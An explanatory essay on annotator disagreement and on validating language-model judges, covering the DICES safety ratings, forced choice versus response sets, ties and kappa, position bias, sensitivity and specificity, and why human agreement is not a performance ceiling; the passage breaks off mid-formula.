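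For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers across age and ethnic groups. They all labelled the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as labelling suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This left 104 raters, including 21 to 25 from each of the four largest ethnic groups.

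A rule against identical labels can also catch a rater who is applying a strict principle. Rater C gave 92% of replies the same boundary score, which would have come close to breaking the rule on that factor.

*GRASP* (2023) uses the DICES labels to compare agreement within each group with agreement between its members and everyone else. Ethnicity made a significant difference on its own, but age and gender did not. Latine women had the highest agreement of any group, both with one another (a coefficient of 0.238) and with other raters (0.199), so they may simply have been more consistent raters.

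Differences were also small in a separate set of safety ratings for images. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports agreement coefficients of 0.257 among Black raters and 0.230 between Black raters and others. Among the broad age, ethnic and gender groups, only this difference remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

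Most of the disagreement was therefore between people in the same group. It could be individual opinion or error, and DICES can't separate the two because each rater labelled each conversation only once. An average over 350 conversations could also hide a strong split between groups on a few of them. With more than 20 raters in a group, a researcher could divide the group in half, find the conversations that one half marked unsafe unusually often, and check whether the other half did the same.

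Even a split that recurs may come from error. Trust and safety experts also labelled the DICES conversations. In 30% of them, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd's majority said "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%. New experts and a new crowd would very likely show a similar gap. The experts may have recognised policy violations that the crowd missed, or they may have been more cautious than the public.

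### Separating the sources in one model

A statistical model can bring these kinds of evidence together. Chew and colleagues treat a label as the result of several influences:

$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is the label that rater $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$, and $f$ is the process that turns the influences into a label.

| Term | What it represents | Data that help to estimate it |
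|---|---|---|
| $\mu_j$ | The reading of the item that people in general share | Many raters on the same item |
| $\delta_{ij}$ | How this rater's considered reading of this item differs from the shared one | The same rater labelling the same item again |
| $\beta_j$ | How difficult or unclear the item is for everyone | Many raters on the same item |
| $\rho_i$ | The rater's tendency across all items, such as strictness or lack of expertise | Many items labelled by the same rater |
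| $\sigma_{ijt}$ | A momentary slip, for example from tiredness | The same rater labelling the same item again |

In the ibuprofen case, $\delta_{ij}$ would be large if a physician had thought about the reply and believed that the chatbot must always ask about kidney disease. If the same physician had overlooked a sentence, the error would be part of $\sigma_{ijt}$. We can't tell the two apart with only one label from each physician, and the psychiatrists' scores have the same limitation. Proponents of the strict view assume that $\delta_{ij}$ is zero, while perspectivists want to preserve it.

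A researcher cannot tell from a large value for a term what caused it. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, describe three people who labelled emotions in a set of 1,677 passages from *The Old Man and the Sea*. Two labelled 1,593 and 1,369 passages, but the third labelled only 184. If a researcher counted the blanks as "no emotion", the third person would seem to have a very unusual view of the book. Öhman and colleagues therefore call such patterns "signatures" instead of causes.

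Chew and colleagues applied their framework to the VariErr data using two definitions of error. Under a shared truth, a label was wrong if it differed from the label whose explanations received the most approval. Under individual truths, a label was wrong if the annotator later rejected their own explanation for it. Error rates varied mostly between items under the shared truth (the standard deviation on the model's log-odds scale was 0.74 between items and 0.30 between annotators). They varied almost entirely between annotators under individual truths (0.05 between items and 1.19 between annotators).

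The second result shows that the four annotators differed in how often they withdrew an explanation. Chew and colleagues take this as a sign of stable individual differences. But some annotators may have been more careless at first or more willing to admit a mistake, which is different from having their own interpretation of the sentences.

Ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of an error under the shared truth compared with unambiguous pairs, but 32% lower odds under individual truths. So annotators tended to stand by their labels on ambiguous pairs even when the consensus counted them as wrong. The definitions partly explain this pattern. A pair counted as ambiguous if annotators accepted more than one label for it, so anyone who chose the less popular of two accepted labels was wrong by the consensus. A label that its annotator later withdrew was also less likely to count as accepted,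 and so less likely to make the pair ambiguous.

The analysis provides little evidence about momentary slips because no annotator labelled a pair a second time. Its two "trials" are two ways of scoring the same original label.

To tell a shared truth from individual ones, Chew and colleagues also modelled whether one annotator accepts another's explanation:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(V_{kij}=1) = \alpha + u_i^{\text{labeller}} + u_k^{\text{judge}} + u_j^{\text{item}} + u_{ik}^{\text{pair}}$$

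$V_{kij}$ is 1 if judge $k$ accepts labeller $i$'s explanation for item $j$, and $\alpha$ sets the overall acceptance rate. The other terms let acceptance vary by labeller, judge, item and labeller-judge pair. If there is a shared truth, the item term should vary far more than the others, because some items are hard for everyone and the people are otherwise interchangeable. If people have individual truths, the labeller and pair terms should dominate, because some people consistently find each other's reasoning convincing and others don't.

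The estimated variances were 1.16 for judges, 0.94 for items, 0.23 for pairs and 0.02 for labellers. Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual truths better, but the labeller and pair terms together vary only about a quarter as much as the item term. The largest differences were in how readily the four judges accepted explanations, and some judges could simply have been stricter than others. The pairs include annotators judging their own explanations, so favouring their own work could account for some of the pair variance. The results look like a mixture of the two cases, which Chew and colleagues expect for most tasks. They caution that their method provides evidence of individual interpretation rather than proof, since two people may agree consistently because they had the same training or use the same shortcut.

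A simpler approach preserves differences between groups and treats the remaining variation as noise. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents such a model, designed to avoid treating a minority group's valid labels as evidence of incompetence. The approach depends on researchers choosing the right groups. In DICES, where most disagreement was within demographic groups, it would probably discard many individual opinions along with the mistakes.

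A false belief can pass all of these tests. Suppose some physicians learned from an outdated guideline that a week of ibuprofen is safe for people with kidney disease. They would give the same label a month later and stand by their explanation. New physicians who learned from the same guideline would agree with them, and a model would classify their shared view as a legitimate interpretation. Only evidence about ibuprofen's effects on patients could show that they were wrong. Medical evidence could also show whether telling users that they are talking to an AI changes their behavior, but it could not settle how much a chatbot's score should drop for not telling them.

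## Choosing an automatic judge by its agreement with people

Physicians can't label every reply from every new version of a chatbot, so many teams use an automatic judge, a language model that rates the outputs of other models. To choose a judge, teams usually have several people label a few hundred outputs, take the majority label for each, run several candidate judges on the same outputs, and keep the one that matches the majority most often. That judge then labels all other outputs without human labelers.

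If the raters misread the rubric in the same way, choosing a judge by its agreement with them favours a judge that misreads it too. This procedure can also select the worse of two judges even when the raters understood everything correctly.

### When a rater finds both answers reasonable

Most rating tasks use forced choice, so the rater must pick exactly one option. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a rater finds more than one option reasonable. A physician who can see both sides of the ibuprofen question must still mark the reply safe or unsafe, and the label doesn't record the doubt. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every reasonable option, so the answer to a yes-or-no question can be "yes", "no" or both.

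An earlier draft, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), treats forced choice as an extra step after the rater has formed a view. Suppose 100 people read a comment and decide whether it is toxic. Thirty find only "yes" reasonable, 40 find only "no" reasonable, and 30 would accept either. If the people who would accept either split evenly when they have to choose, the forced choices are

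$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.30 \\ 0.40 \\ 0.30 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.45 \\ 0.55 \end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of the matrix represent raters who think only "yes" is reasonable, only "no" is reasonable, or both are. Each column gives the chance that such a rater answers yes (top row) or no (bottom row). The majority label is "not toxic", with 55% of the votes, but 60 of the 100 people thought "toxic" was a reasonable answer. If a company removes any comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic, it would remove this one if it used the response sets and keep it if it used the forced choices.

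The 45–55 split isn't enough to infer what people thought. It could come from 45 people who accepted only "yes" and 55 who accepted only "no", with nobody in doubt. It could also come from 15 who accepted only "yes", 55 who accepted only "no", and 30 in doubt who all answered "yes". The forced choices give one independent number, but describing the views behind them takes two, and how people resolve their doubt is also unknown.

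Clearer instructions can solve this. Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to choose it whenever they find both answers reasonable, so that each possible view has its own label. Under a rule such as "if in doubt, answer yes", 60% of answers would be yes, matching the share of people who find "yes" reasonable, but the team couldn't tell how many of those people were in doubt.

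Response sets can contain mistakes too, since a rater can overlook a reasonable option or mark both options to avoid thinking. The draft represents these errors in a second matrix. For simplicity, it assumes that all raters make these errors at the same rates on a given item and resolve doubt in the same way. That seems unlikely for raters as different as the three psychiatrists who scored mental health replies.

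A team can pick the worse judge if people and models choose differently when either label is reasonable. Suppose 80 of 100 replies are clear cases and the other 20 could reasonably be labeled harmful or harmless, and that people who have to choose call those 20 harmless. A careful judge labels all 80 clear replies correctly and rates both labels as reasonable for the other 20, but calls them harmful when it has to choose. A careless judge gets 10 of the clear replies wrong and calls the 20 open ones harmless. The careful judge matches people on 80 replies and the careless judge on 90, so the team picks the careless one. If the team had collected response sets, which list every label a rater considers reasonable, from both people and judges, the careful judge would have matched people on all 100.

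Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. Judges selected by forced choice performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by response sets, though the difference would be smaller for a typical team. A team can avoid this loss by asking its raters for response sets instead of forced choices on the few hundred outputs they were already going to label, without needing a better model.

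### Ties in comparisons between two replies

Many automatic judges compare two replies and pick the better one. A rater who thinks either reply could reasonably be picked can call the pair a tie. Researchers often leave ties out when they calculate agreement, which makes some published figures hard to interpret.

For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models on three benchmarks: MT-Bench, where experts recorded which of two chatbot replies they preferred or called a tie; JudgeBench, where one reply is objectively correct; and RewardBench, which pairs a chosen reply with a rejected one. On MT-Bench, the models matched the human label on 79–85% of pairs, but their kappas were 0.38 to 0.51. Every model's kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below its raw agreement, a gap that Norman and colleagues attribute to chance agreement.

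Chance agreement can't explain a gap that large. If two labels are equally common, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. With three equally common labels, as Norman and colleagues describe MT-Bench, kappa would be about 0.78. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the same raw agreement gives almost exactly the kappa we would expect.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MT-Bench | Mixtral 8x22B on RewardBench |
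|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| Kappa reported | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Kappa expected with two equally common labels | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The likely explanation is ties. Norman and colleagues exclude pairs that people called ties from raw agreement, but they appear to include them in kappa. Suppose people call 20 of 100 pairs ties and split the other 80 evenly between the two replies. A judge that never calls a tie picks the right winner in 68 of the 80. Its raw agreement is 68 out of 80, or 85%. On all 100 pairs, it agrees with people 68% of the time. Chance agreement is 40%, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.47. Of the 38-point gap between raw agreement and kappa, 17 points come from ties and 21 from the correction for chance.

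So a judge with 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48 may be quite good at picking winners but bad at recognising ties. This can matter when a team compares two very similar models, because many pairs will have no clear winner, and a judge that always names one can turn a small stylistic preference into an apparent lead. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) lists the handling of ties among the things every report on an automatic judge should state.

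The choice of benchmark can matter as much as the statistic. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and the twentieth on JudgeBench, so it matched people's preferences fairly well but was bad at telling which of two answers was correct. Ranks on MT-Bench could also easily change because the kappas are so close together, whereas the same judges ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench. Yang and colleagues used four other sets of human labels and likewise found no judge that was best on all of them. A team that needs a judge of medical accuracy would learn little from a benchmark of general preferences.

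### Judges that repeat themselves

Teams often check that a judge gives the same verdict when given the same item again. Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99 on this check, yet they favoured replies because of their position. The researchers showed each pair of replies in both orders, so a judge with no position bias would pick each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B was 19 percentage points away from half, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5.

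A person giving the same label again two weeks later is some evidence of a settled view, but a model's repeated answer is much weaker evidence. Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so a high repeatability score was almost guaranteed.

Position bias is easy to find and mostly easy to fix. The team runs every comparison in both orders and counts a win only if the same reply wins both times. Even the better judges need this check, though less than others do. Yang and colleagues found that MiniMax-M2.7, the most accurate judge on one of their datasets, changed 14.7% of its verdicts on another when they reversed the order of the replies. The smallest model they tested changed 32%.

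A judge can also be stable because it is insensitive to changes in the text. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* by making small edits to scientific claims. Some edits changed only the formatting, tone or word order. Others made the claim go beyond the evidence, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins" or by deleting "may". Three people independently decided whether each edit changed how much the sentence claimed, and the researchers kept only the edits that a majority said had the intended effect.

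Seven judges changed their verdict on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning, although they looked reliable on the edits that preserved it, keeping the same verdict on 94.5%. They detected 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", and 21% of those that removed a hedge. The best of the seven, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44% of the meaningful edits.

These figures depend partly on how Chen and colleagues set up the test. Each judge gave a score, and the researchers set the cut-off between verdicts so that the judge's verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the harmless edits. With a less strict cut-off, the judges would have caught more of the meaningful edits but raised more false alarms. The judges were mostly small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones may do better. But teams often choose inexpensive models because they have many outputs to label.

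Agreement with people might not reveal that a judge relies on surface features. Chen and colleagues trained a simple predictor on features such as length, punctuation and formatting, with no access to what the replies meant. It matched 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. On RewardBench, always preferring the shorter reply was right 59.7% of the time, because the benchmark's designers overcorrected when trying to prevent a bias towards long replies.

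The judges in Norman and colleagues' study matched 79–85% of the MT-Bench votes, so they were probably using more than surface features. But a team that sees 70% agreement on this kind of data should not assume that the judge's verdicts depended on what the replies meant. The team can run a similar predictor on its own labels to see how much agreement surface features alone can produce. It can also run a smaller version of Chen and colleagues' test, inserting a dangerous sentence into 50 safe replies and counting how many verdicts change.

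### When the behaviour is rare

A missed harmful output and a false alarm count equally against a judge's agreement with people. When harmful outputs are rare, a judge can miss many of them without losing much agreement. To detect these misses, a team needs each judge's sensitivity (the share of harmful outputs that it flags) as well as its specificity (the share of harmless outputs that it clears).

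Suppose a team has 2,000 outputs with correct labels, of which 100 (5%) are harmful, and uses them to compare two judges.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Harmful outputs flagged, out of 100 | 60 | 95 |
| Harmless outputs flagged, out of 1,900 | 19 | 133 |
| Agreement with the correct labels | 97% | 93% |
| Kappa | 0.66 | 0.55 |

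Judge A has higher agreement and kappa than judge B, but it misses 40 of the 100 harmful outputs, while judge B misses 5. Which judge is the better choice depends on how the team plans to use it.

Suppose the team wants to compare two chatbots. If a share $x$ of a chatbot's outputs are harmful, the share that the judge flags is

$$y = \text{sensitivity} \times x + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - x)$$

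If the true rates of two chatbots differ by $\Delta x$, the measured rates differ on average by

$$\Delta y = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)\,\Delta x$$

The expression in brackets is Youden's $J$, a statistic from medical testing. $J$ is 0 for a judge that flags outputs at random and 1 for a perfect judge. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue that teams should choose judges by $J$ or by the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges in the same order.

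Judge A's $J$ is 0.59 and judge B's is 0.88. If 3% of one chatbot's outputs and 7% of the other's are harmful, A would label 2.77% and 5.13% as harmful on average, and B would label 9.64% and 13.16%. The true gap of 4 points shrinks to 2.36 points under A and 3.52 under B.

However, B's rates are much too high. At a true rate of 5%, A flags about 4% of outputs and B flags 11.4%. A team that publishes one chatbot's uncorrected rate would be closer to the truth with A. If the team knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the rate by subtracting the false alarm rate from the flagged rate and dividing by $J$. For B, this gives (0.114 − 0.07) / 0.88 = 0.05.

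B's false alarms also add sampling noise to every measurement. When about 5% of outputs are harmful, this noise slightly outweighs B's advantage in preserving the gap, so a team would need about 20% more outputs with B than with A to detect the same small difference between two chatbots. When 30% are harmful, which is plausible if testers are trying to provoke the chatbot, the team would need about 50% more outputs with A than with B. The two judges require about the same number of outputs when 8% are harmful.

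Kappa switches its preference from A to B at about 9%, which is nearly the same point. This is not a coincidence. Kappa is usually close to the correlation between a judge's verdicts and the correct labels, and for a given harmful rate, that correlation ranks judges by how well a small difference stands out from the noise. So kappa can be a sensible guide if the harmful rate in the validation sample is similar to the rates of the chatbots the team will compare. If the team picks a judge on ordinary traffic and then uses it on deliberate attacks, kappa may have picked the wrong one. $J$ doesn't have this problem, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common harmful outputs are. (With equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, kappa and $J$ are identical.)

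Collot and colleagues give a similar example from their own work at Meta. In a sample where 8.3% of outputs violated a policy, one judge had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and a second had 0.57 and 0.92. The second judge was more accurate, by 90% to 85%, even though it missed more violations. Collot and colleagues call it the wrong choice. But by the noise calculation above, detecting a small difference between chatbots would take almost the same number of outputs with either judge. The more sensitive judge is clearly better for finding violations and for showing the size of a gap, but not clearly better for ranking two similar chatbots.

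They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each of which then ranked five models. Choosing the judge with the highest average of sensitivity and specificity identified the best one 75% of the time, compared with 68% for choosing by plain accuracy. The simulated judges' error rates were random, so many judges were no better than guessing. Real candidates are usually more alike, so the difference between the two methods could be larger or smaller in practice.

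They also object that kappa measures how consistent raters are with each other, not how accurate they are. In most evaluations, though, accuracy is measured against labels that people agreed on, so sensitivity and specificity also measure agreement with people. They do so separately for the outputs those people called harmful and harmless, which is useful but does not correct mistakes in the human labels.

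Estimating sensitivity takes many harmful examples. If 5% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 harmful ones. If a judge flags 9 of those, its estimated sensitivity is 0.60, with a 95% interval from about 0.36 to 0.80. The team therefore needs to find more harmful outputs, perhaps by trying to provoke them, but these may be easier or harder to recognise than the ones that occur naturally.

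All of this assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate on every chatbot. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, since some judges favour outputs from related models. Like the raters who disliked short replies, such a judge can make two equally safe chatbots look different, however many outputs it labels. Also, if the 40% of harmful outputs that judge A misses are the subtle ones, a chatbot that causes harm subtly could look safest. To check for either problem, the team has to measure the judge's errors separately for each chatbot.

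### Comparing the judge with a human rater

Agreement is still useful for choosing a judge. It takes little effort to measure with labels the team already has, and it quickly reveals a judge that has misunderstood the task. Even picking by plain accuracy found the best of the three simulated judges about twice as often as chance would. In Yang and colleagues' study, the judges that matched the human labels more often were much less affected by the order of the replies. If the candidates agree with people 60%, 84% and 86% of the time, a team can safely drop the worst one, then use error rates and edited replies to decide between the other two.

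A judge's agreement score needs a baseline, because people don't always match the majority either. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the judge with individual raters. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items.

1. The team sets aside one rater's labels.
2. For each item, it calculates how well the judge agrees with the remaining raters, and how well the rater it set aside agrees with them.
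3. It counts how often the judge does at least as well as the rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. A statistical test compares the two shares. The judge gets a small allowance because it costs less than a person.
5. The team repeats this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

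Suppose two physicians and the judge mark a reply unsafe, and a third physician marks it safe. When the team sets aside the third physician, the judge agrees with both remaining physicians and the third agrees with neither, so the judge does better. When the team sets aside either of the other two, that physician and the judge have given the same label, so they tie.

Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them. The test gives a clear yes or no, unlike a raw score of 0.6 or 0.8. But a yes means only that the judge is about as good as another rater from the same group, and the team using the test decides how large an allowance to make for cost.

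The test also works best when the same people label all the items, which is rare in crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to items with different raters. The adapted test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the judge passes if the replacement raises disagreement by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. With the paper's standard prompts, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. The dataset often mattered more than the judge. Every judge passed on one set of restaurant-review labels, and none passed on a set about persuasion.

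The best evidence that this kind of test tracks accuracy comes from one of the datasets, which contains photographs of objects with known correct labels. Individual people labelled them correctly 94% of the time. Omar and colleagues tried 45 combinations of model and prompt on this dataset. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as the people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. However, people are very good at recognising objects, so labels that agree with theirs are usually right. The test should work less well where people often make the same mistake.

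The test can also work badly when people hardly agree. The allowance grows with human disagreement, so a judge that answers at random can pass when alpha is below about 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if alpha is at least 0.2.

A judge can pass by agreeing with most raters while doing badly with some of them. On DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that over 100 people labelled for safety, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters. When they repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. Most disagreement among DICES raters was within groups, so a failure in one group is weak evidence of a difference in values, but a team that wants to represent each group would need to investigate it.

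Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors the judge shares with people. If all the raters misread "safe" in the same way, a judge that applied the rubric correctly could fail, while one that shared their misreading would pass.

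## Ranking models against majority labels and human agreement levels

Research teams also use human agreement to interpret a model's score. If two physicians agree on 75% of labels and a model matches a physician on 75%, the team may report that the model has reached human level. Some researchers treat 75% as the highest score any model could get, assuming that a model can't agree with people more often than they agree with one another. *Rule Writing or Annotation*, an early comparison of ways to build software that finds noun phrases, treats the annotators' own scores on test sentences as an upper bound for any system trained on their labels. If this limit existed, there would be no point in comparing models that had reached it.

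### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

On a two-label task, two raters who are each 85% accurate and make independent errors agree 74.5% of the time. A model that is always right agrees with either rater 85% of the time. This exceeds the supposed ceiling, the raters' agreement with each other, by 10.5 points because only the rater's errors cause disagreement with the model.

If a rater's accuracy is $a$, a model's accuracy is $m$ and the two labels are equally common, the kappa between them is

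$$\kappa = (2m-1)(2a-1)$$

A perfect model's kappa with one rater is $2a-1$, while the kappa between two such raters is $(2a-1)^2$. A model's kappa with one rater therefore cannot exceed the square root of the raters' kappa with each other. Here the raters' kappa is 0.49, so the limit is 0.70.

In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) made this objection with simulations. Two simulated annotators chose between two labels at random, with probabilities that depended on one number describing the item. A simple statistical model then learned from 1,000 of their labels. Over 100 runs, its kappa with the annotators averaged about 0.35, while their kappa with each other averaged 0.16. The model did better because it always chose the more probable label, and the annotators sometimes didn't.

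Real systems have also beaten the agreement between annotators. Richie and colleagues cite an earlier review that found 20 such systems across six papers. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) notes that part-of-speech tagging software had been over 97% accurate on a standard test set for more than a decade, which was higher than the agreement between people who labelled 300 sentences from that set.

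Researchers who believe in the ceiling can end up abandoning a useful benchmark. In 2015, researchers introducing a new word-similarity benchmark justified it partly by saying that automatic methods had reached the ceiling on older ones. Richie and colleagues cite WordSim-353 as one of those older benchmarks. But Wong and Paritosh later found that WordSim-353's scores, which average ratings from 13 people, are far more reliable than single ratings, so the benchmark could probably have separated models well beyond that ceiling.

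Human agreement helps predict how well a model will score, with a correlation of 0.48 between the two across the simulated runs. In further simulations, Richie and colleagues hid from the model some of the information that the annotators used, and the model could then fall below human agreement. A model that stops improving at the human level may just lack information that the raters have.

### When agreement ranks the worse model first

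The comparison changes if the raters share a misreading, like those who thought "safe" only required accurate statements and labeled 68% of replies correctly. Suppose one model labels every reply correctly, and another has the raters' misreading and makes slips at the same rate they do.

| | Independent errors | Shared misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two raters | 74.5% | 90.5% |
| Perfect model's agreement with a rater | 85% | 68% |
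| Agreement with a rater for a model that labels as the raters do | 74.5% | 90.5% |
| That model's accuracy | 85% | 68% |

Ranking by agreement puts the perfect model first when the raters make independent errors. But if they share the misreading, the perfect model scores 22.5 points lower than a model that is wrong on almost a third of the replies, and the worse model would also appear to have reached human level.

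A majority vote doesn't solve this. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) offers a proof that accuracy against combined human labels is a lower bound on a model's true accuracy. This holds in the case of independent errors, where an 85% accurate model would match the majority of five raters about 83% of the time. But any such bound must assume that the model and the raters don't share misreadings. The model that misreads "safe" would match the majority of five raters who misread it the same way about 95% of the time, though its true accuracy is 68%.

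Even when errors are independent, a model that passes the human level may be much worse than the best human rater. Suppose one rater is 95% accurate and the other is 65% accurate, so they agree on 63.5% of items. A model that is 75% accurate agrees with the first on 72.5% and with the second on 57.5%, an average of 65%. It passes the human level but makes five times as many errors as the better rater, so passing that level does not prove that a model is as good as people.

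### How benchmarks report the human level

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, compare models with human professionals on work from 44 occupations. Experts see unlabelled pieces of work for the same task and rank them. This takes over an hour per comparison on average, so the researchers also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. A comparison scores 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if it prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders with scores $H_1$ and $H_2$ is

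$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - |H_1 - H_2|\big]$$

When one rater calls a comparison a win and the other calls it a tie, that counts as half an agreement. Pairs of experts averaged 70.8% agreement, and the automated grader averaged 65.7% agreement with the experts.

The five-point gap is larger than it looks because graders who guessed at random would average 50% agreement. The automated grader achieved about three-quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance. If we ignore ties and assume that every comparison has a right answer, that wins and losses are equally common, and that errors are independent, these figures imply that the experts are about 82% accurate and the grader about 74%.

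The chance baseline also depends on the model. If experts prefer the professional's work in 90% of comparisons, chance agreement is 82%. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the least capable models. They attribute this to weak work being easier to distinguish from a professional's, but some of the higher agreement could be due to chance. Patwardhan and colleagues consider the usual chance-corrected coefficients less directly applicable because the scores are ordered, but Krippendorff's alpha can handle ordered scores.

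The more serious problem for rankings is that the grader agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models often favour their own responses. Average agreement would not reveal such a bias, even if it equalled the agreement between experts. The researchers still recommend expert grading and do not treat the automated grader as a full substitute.

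Some researchers treat it as a good sign when people agree more with a model than with one another. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, used a language model to label the steps in AI agents' reasoning, such as forming a hypothesis or running a test, and the links between steps. Three experts reviewed its labels for 25 runs. They agreed with the model on 95.7% of the labels and with one another on 92.6%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the quality of the model's labels is comparable to, and slightly above, agreement among experts.

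This result follows almost automatically from how they measured agreement. The experts marked the model's own labels as correct or incorrect and rejected few of them. If two experts reject the same number of labels, they will agree less with each other than with the model unless at least half of their rejections coincide. One expert rejected 7.2% of the labels for steps and another rejected 0.7%. They agreed with each other on 92.1%, as we would expect if they never rejected the same label.

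The stricter expert may have found real mistakes that the other missed, in which case the model was wrong on at least 7% of the steps. Or the stricter expert may have been wrong. The experts' overall kappa was 0.067, close to chance. Because nearly all the verdicts were "correct", Ríos-García and colleagues prefer PABAK, which was 0.853. But PABAK can be high even if the experts didn't agree on any of the model's errors.

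Averages can also hide which person the model agrees with. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), a panel of language models matched one annotator on 76% of 100 observations and another on 90%, while the annotators matched each other on 76%. For the distinction behind the paper's main result, the panel's kappas with the two people were 0.71 and 0.81, and the kappa between the people was 0.68. The paper presents this as validation. The panel and the second annotator may both have been right where the first was wrong, or they may have shared a labeling habit. One of the annotators had expertise in safety and compliance, so it matters which one the panel agreed with more.

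When a model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, researchers often conclude that the task is hard for everyone. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) suggests this after finding a kappa of 0.52 between its automatic judge and a person, and 0.54 between two people. The explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the judge and the people should struggle with the same responses, and two similar coefficients can't show whether they do.

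Nakamura and colleagues found that the same texts tended to divide both people and models, and therefore conclude that there is little reason to prefer careful human coders to recent models on quality alone. That shared pattern is better evidence of parity than two similar coefficients, but it doesn't rule out shared mistakes. The people and models all used the same codebooks, which the researchers had written from published articles with help from GPT-5.5. If a codebook misdescribed a concept, both groups would have made the same error by following it.

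In *AcuityBench*, a benchmark of medical urgency, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) draw a narrower conclusion from similar figures. Their automatic judge matched one human rater on 74.8% of replies and the other on 83.8%, while the raters matched each other on 73.3%. They say this comparison tests whether others can apply the rubric in the same way, not whether the labels are clinically correct.

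### How combining labels changes a ranking

A majority vote treats a narrow win the same as a unanimous one, and this can change which model ranks first. Suppose five physicians judge 100 replies from each of two chatbots. Every reply from the first chatbot gets three "safe" votes and two "unsafe" votes. The second chatbot gets five "safe" votes on 90 replies and two on the other 10. The first chatbot ranks higher by majority vote, with 100% of its replies labeled safe compared with 90% for the second. But the second ranks higher by average share of "safe" votes, with 94% compared with 60% for the first.

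The same problem affects models that make diagnoses. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that reducing doctors' labels to one answer favours models that match that answer over models that predict realistic uncertainty. It cites a 2018 study in which rankings in biomedical image competitions changed with the choice of annotators and the method of combining their labels. It also notes that in dermatology, even examining tissue under a microscope, which doctors treat as the gold standard, produces only moderate agreement.

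*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites work by David Stutz and colleagues that addressed this problem in evaluating dermatology systems under uncertain ground truth. Suppose the available labels imply a 60% chance that a rash is eczema and a 40% chance that it is psoriasis. A model that answers "eczema" has a 60% chance of being right, but scoring it against the majority label gives it full credit. A team can account for this uncertainty in the ranking by drawing many possible sets of correct labels, scoring every model against each set, and reporting how often each model comes first.

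Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, propose a method that keeps the uncertainty in each item's score. It first estimates each rater's errors and the probability of each correct label, much as the Dawid-Skene model does. It then gives the item its expected credit:

$$\text{credit}(i) = \sum_c \gamma_{ic}\, v(c)$$

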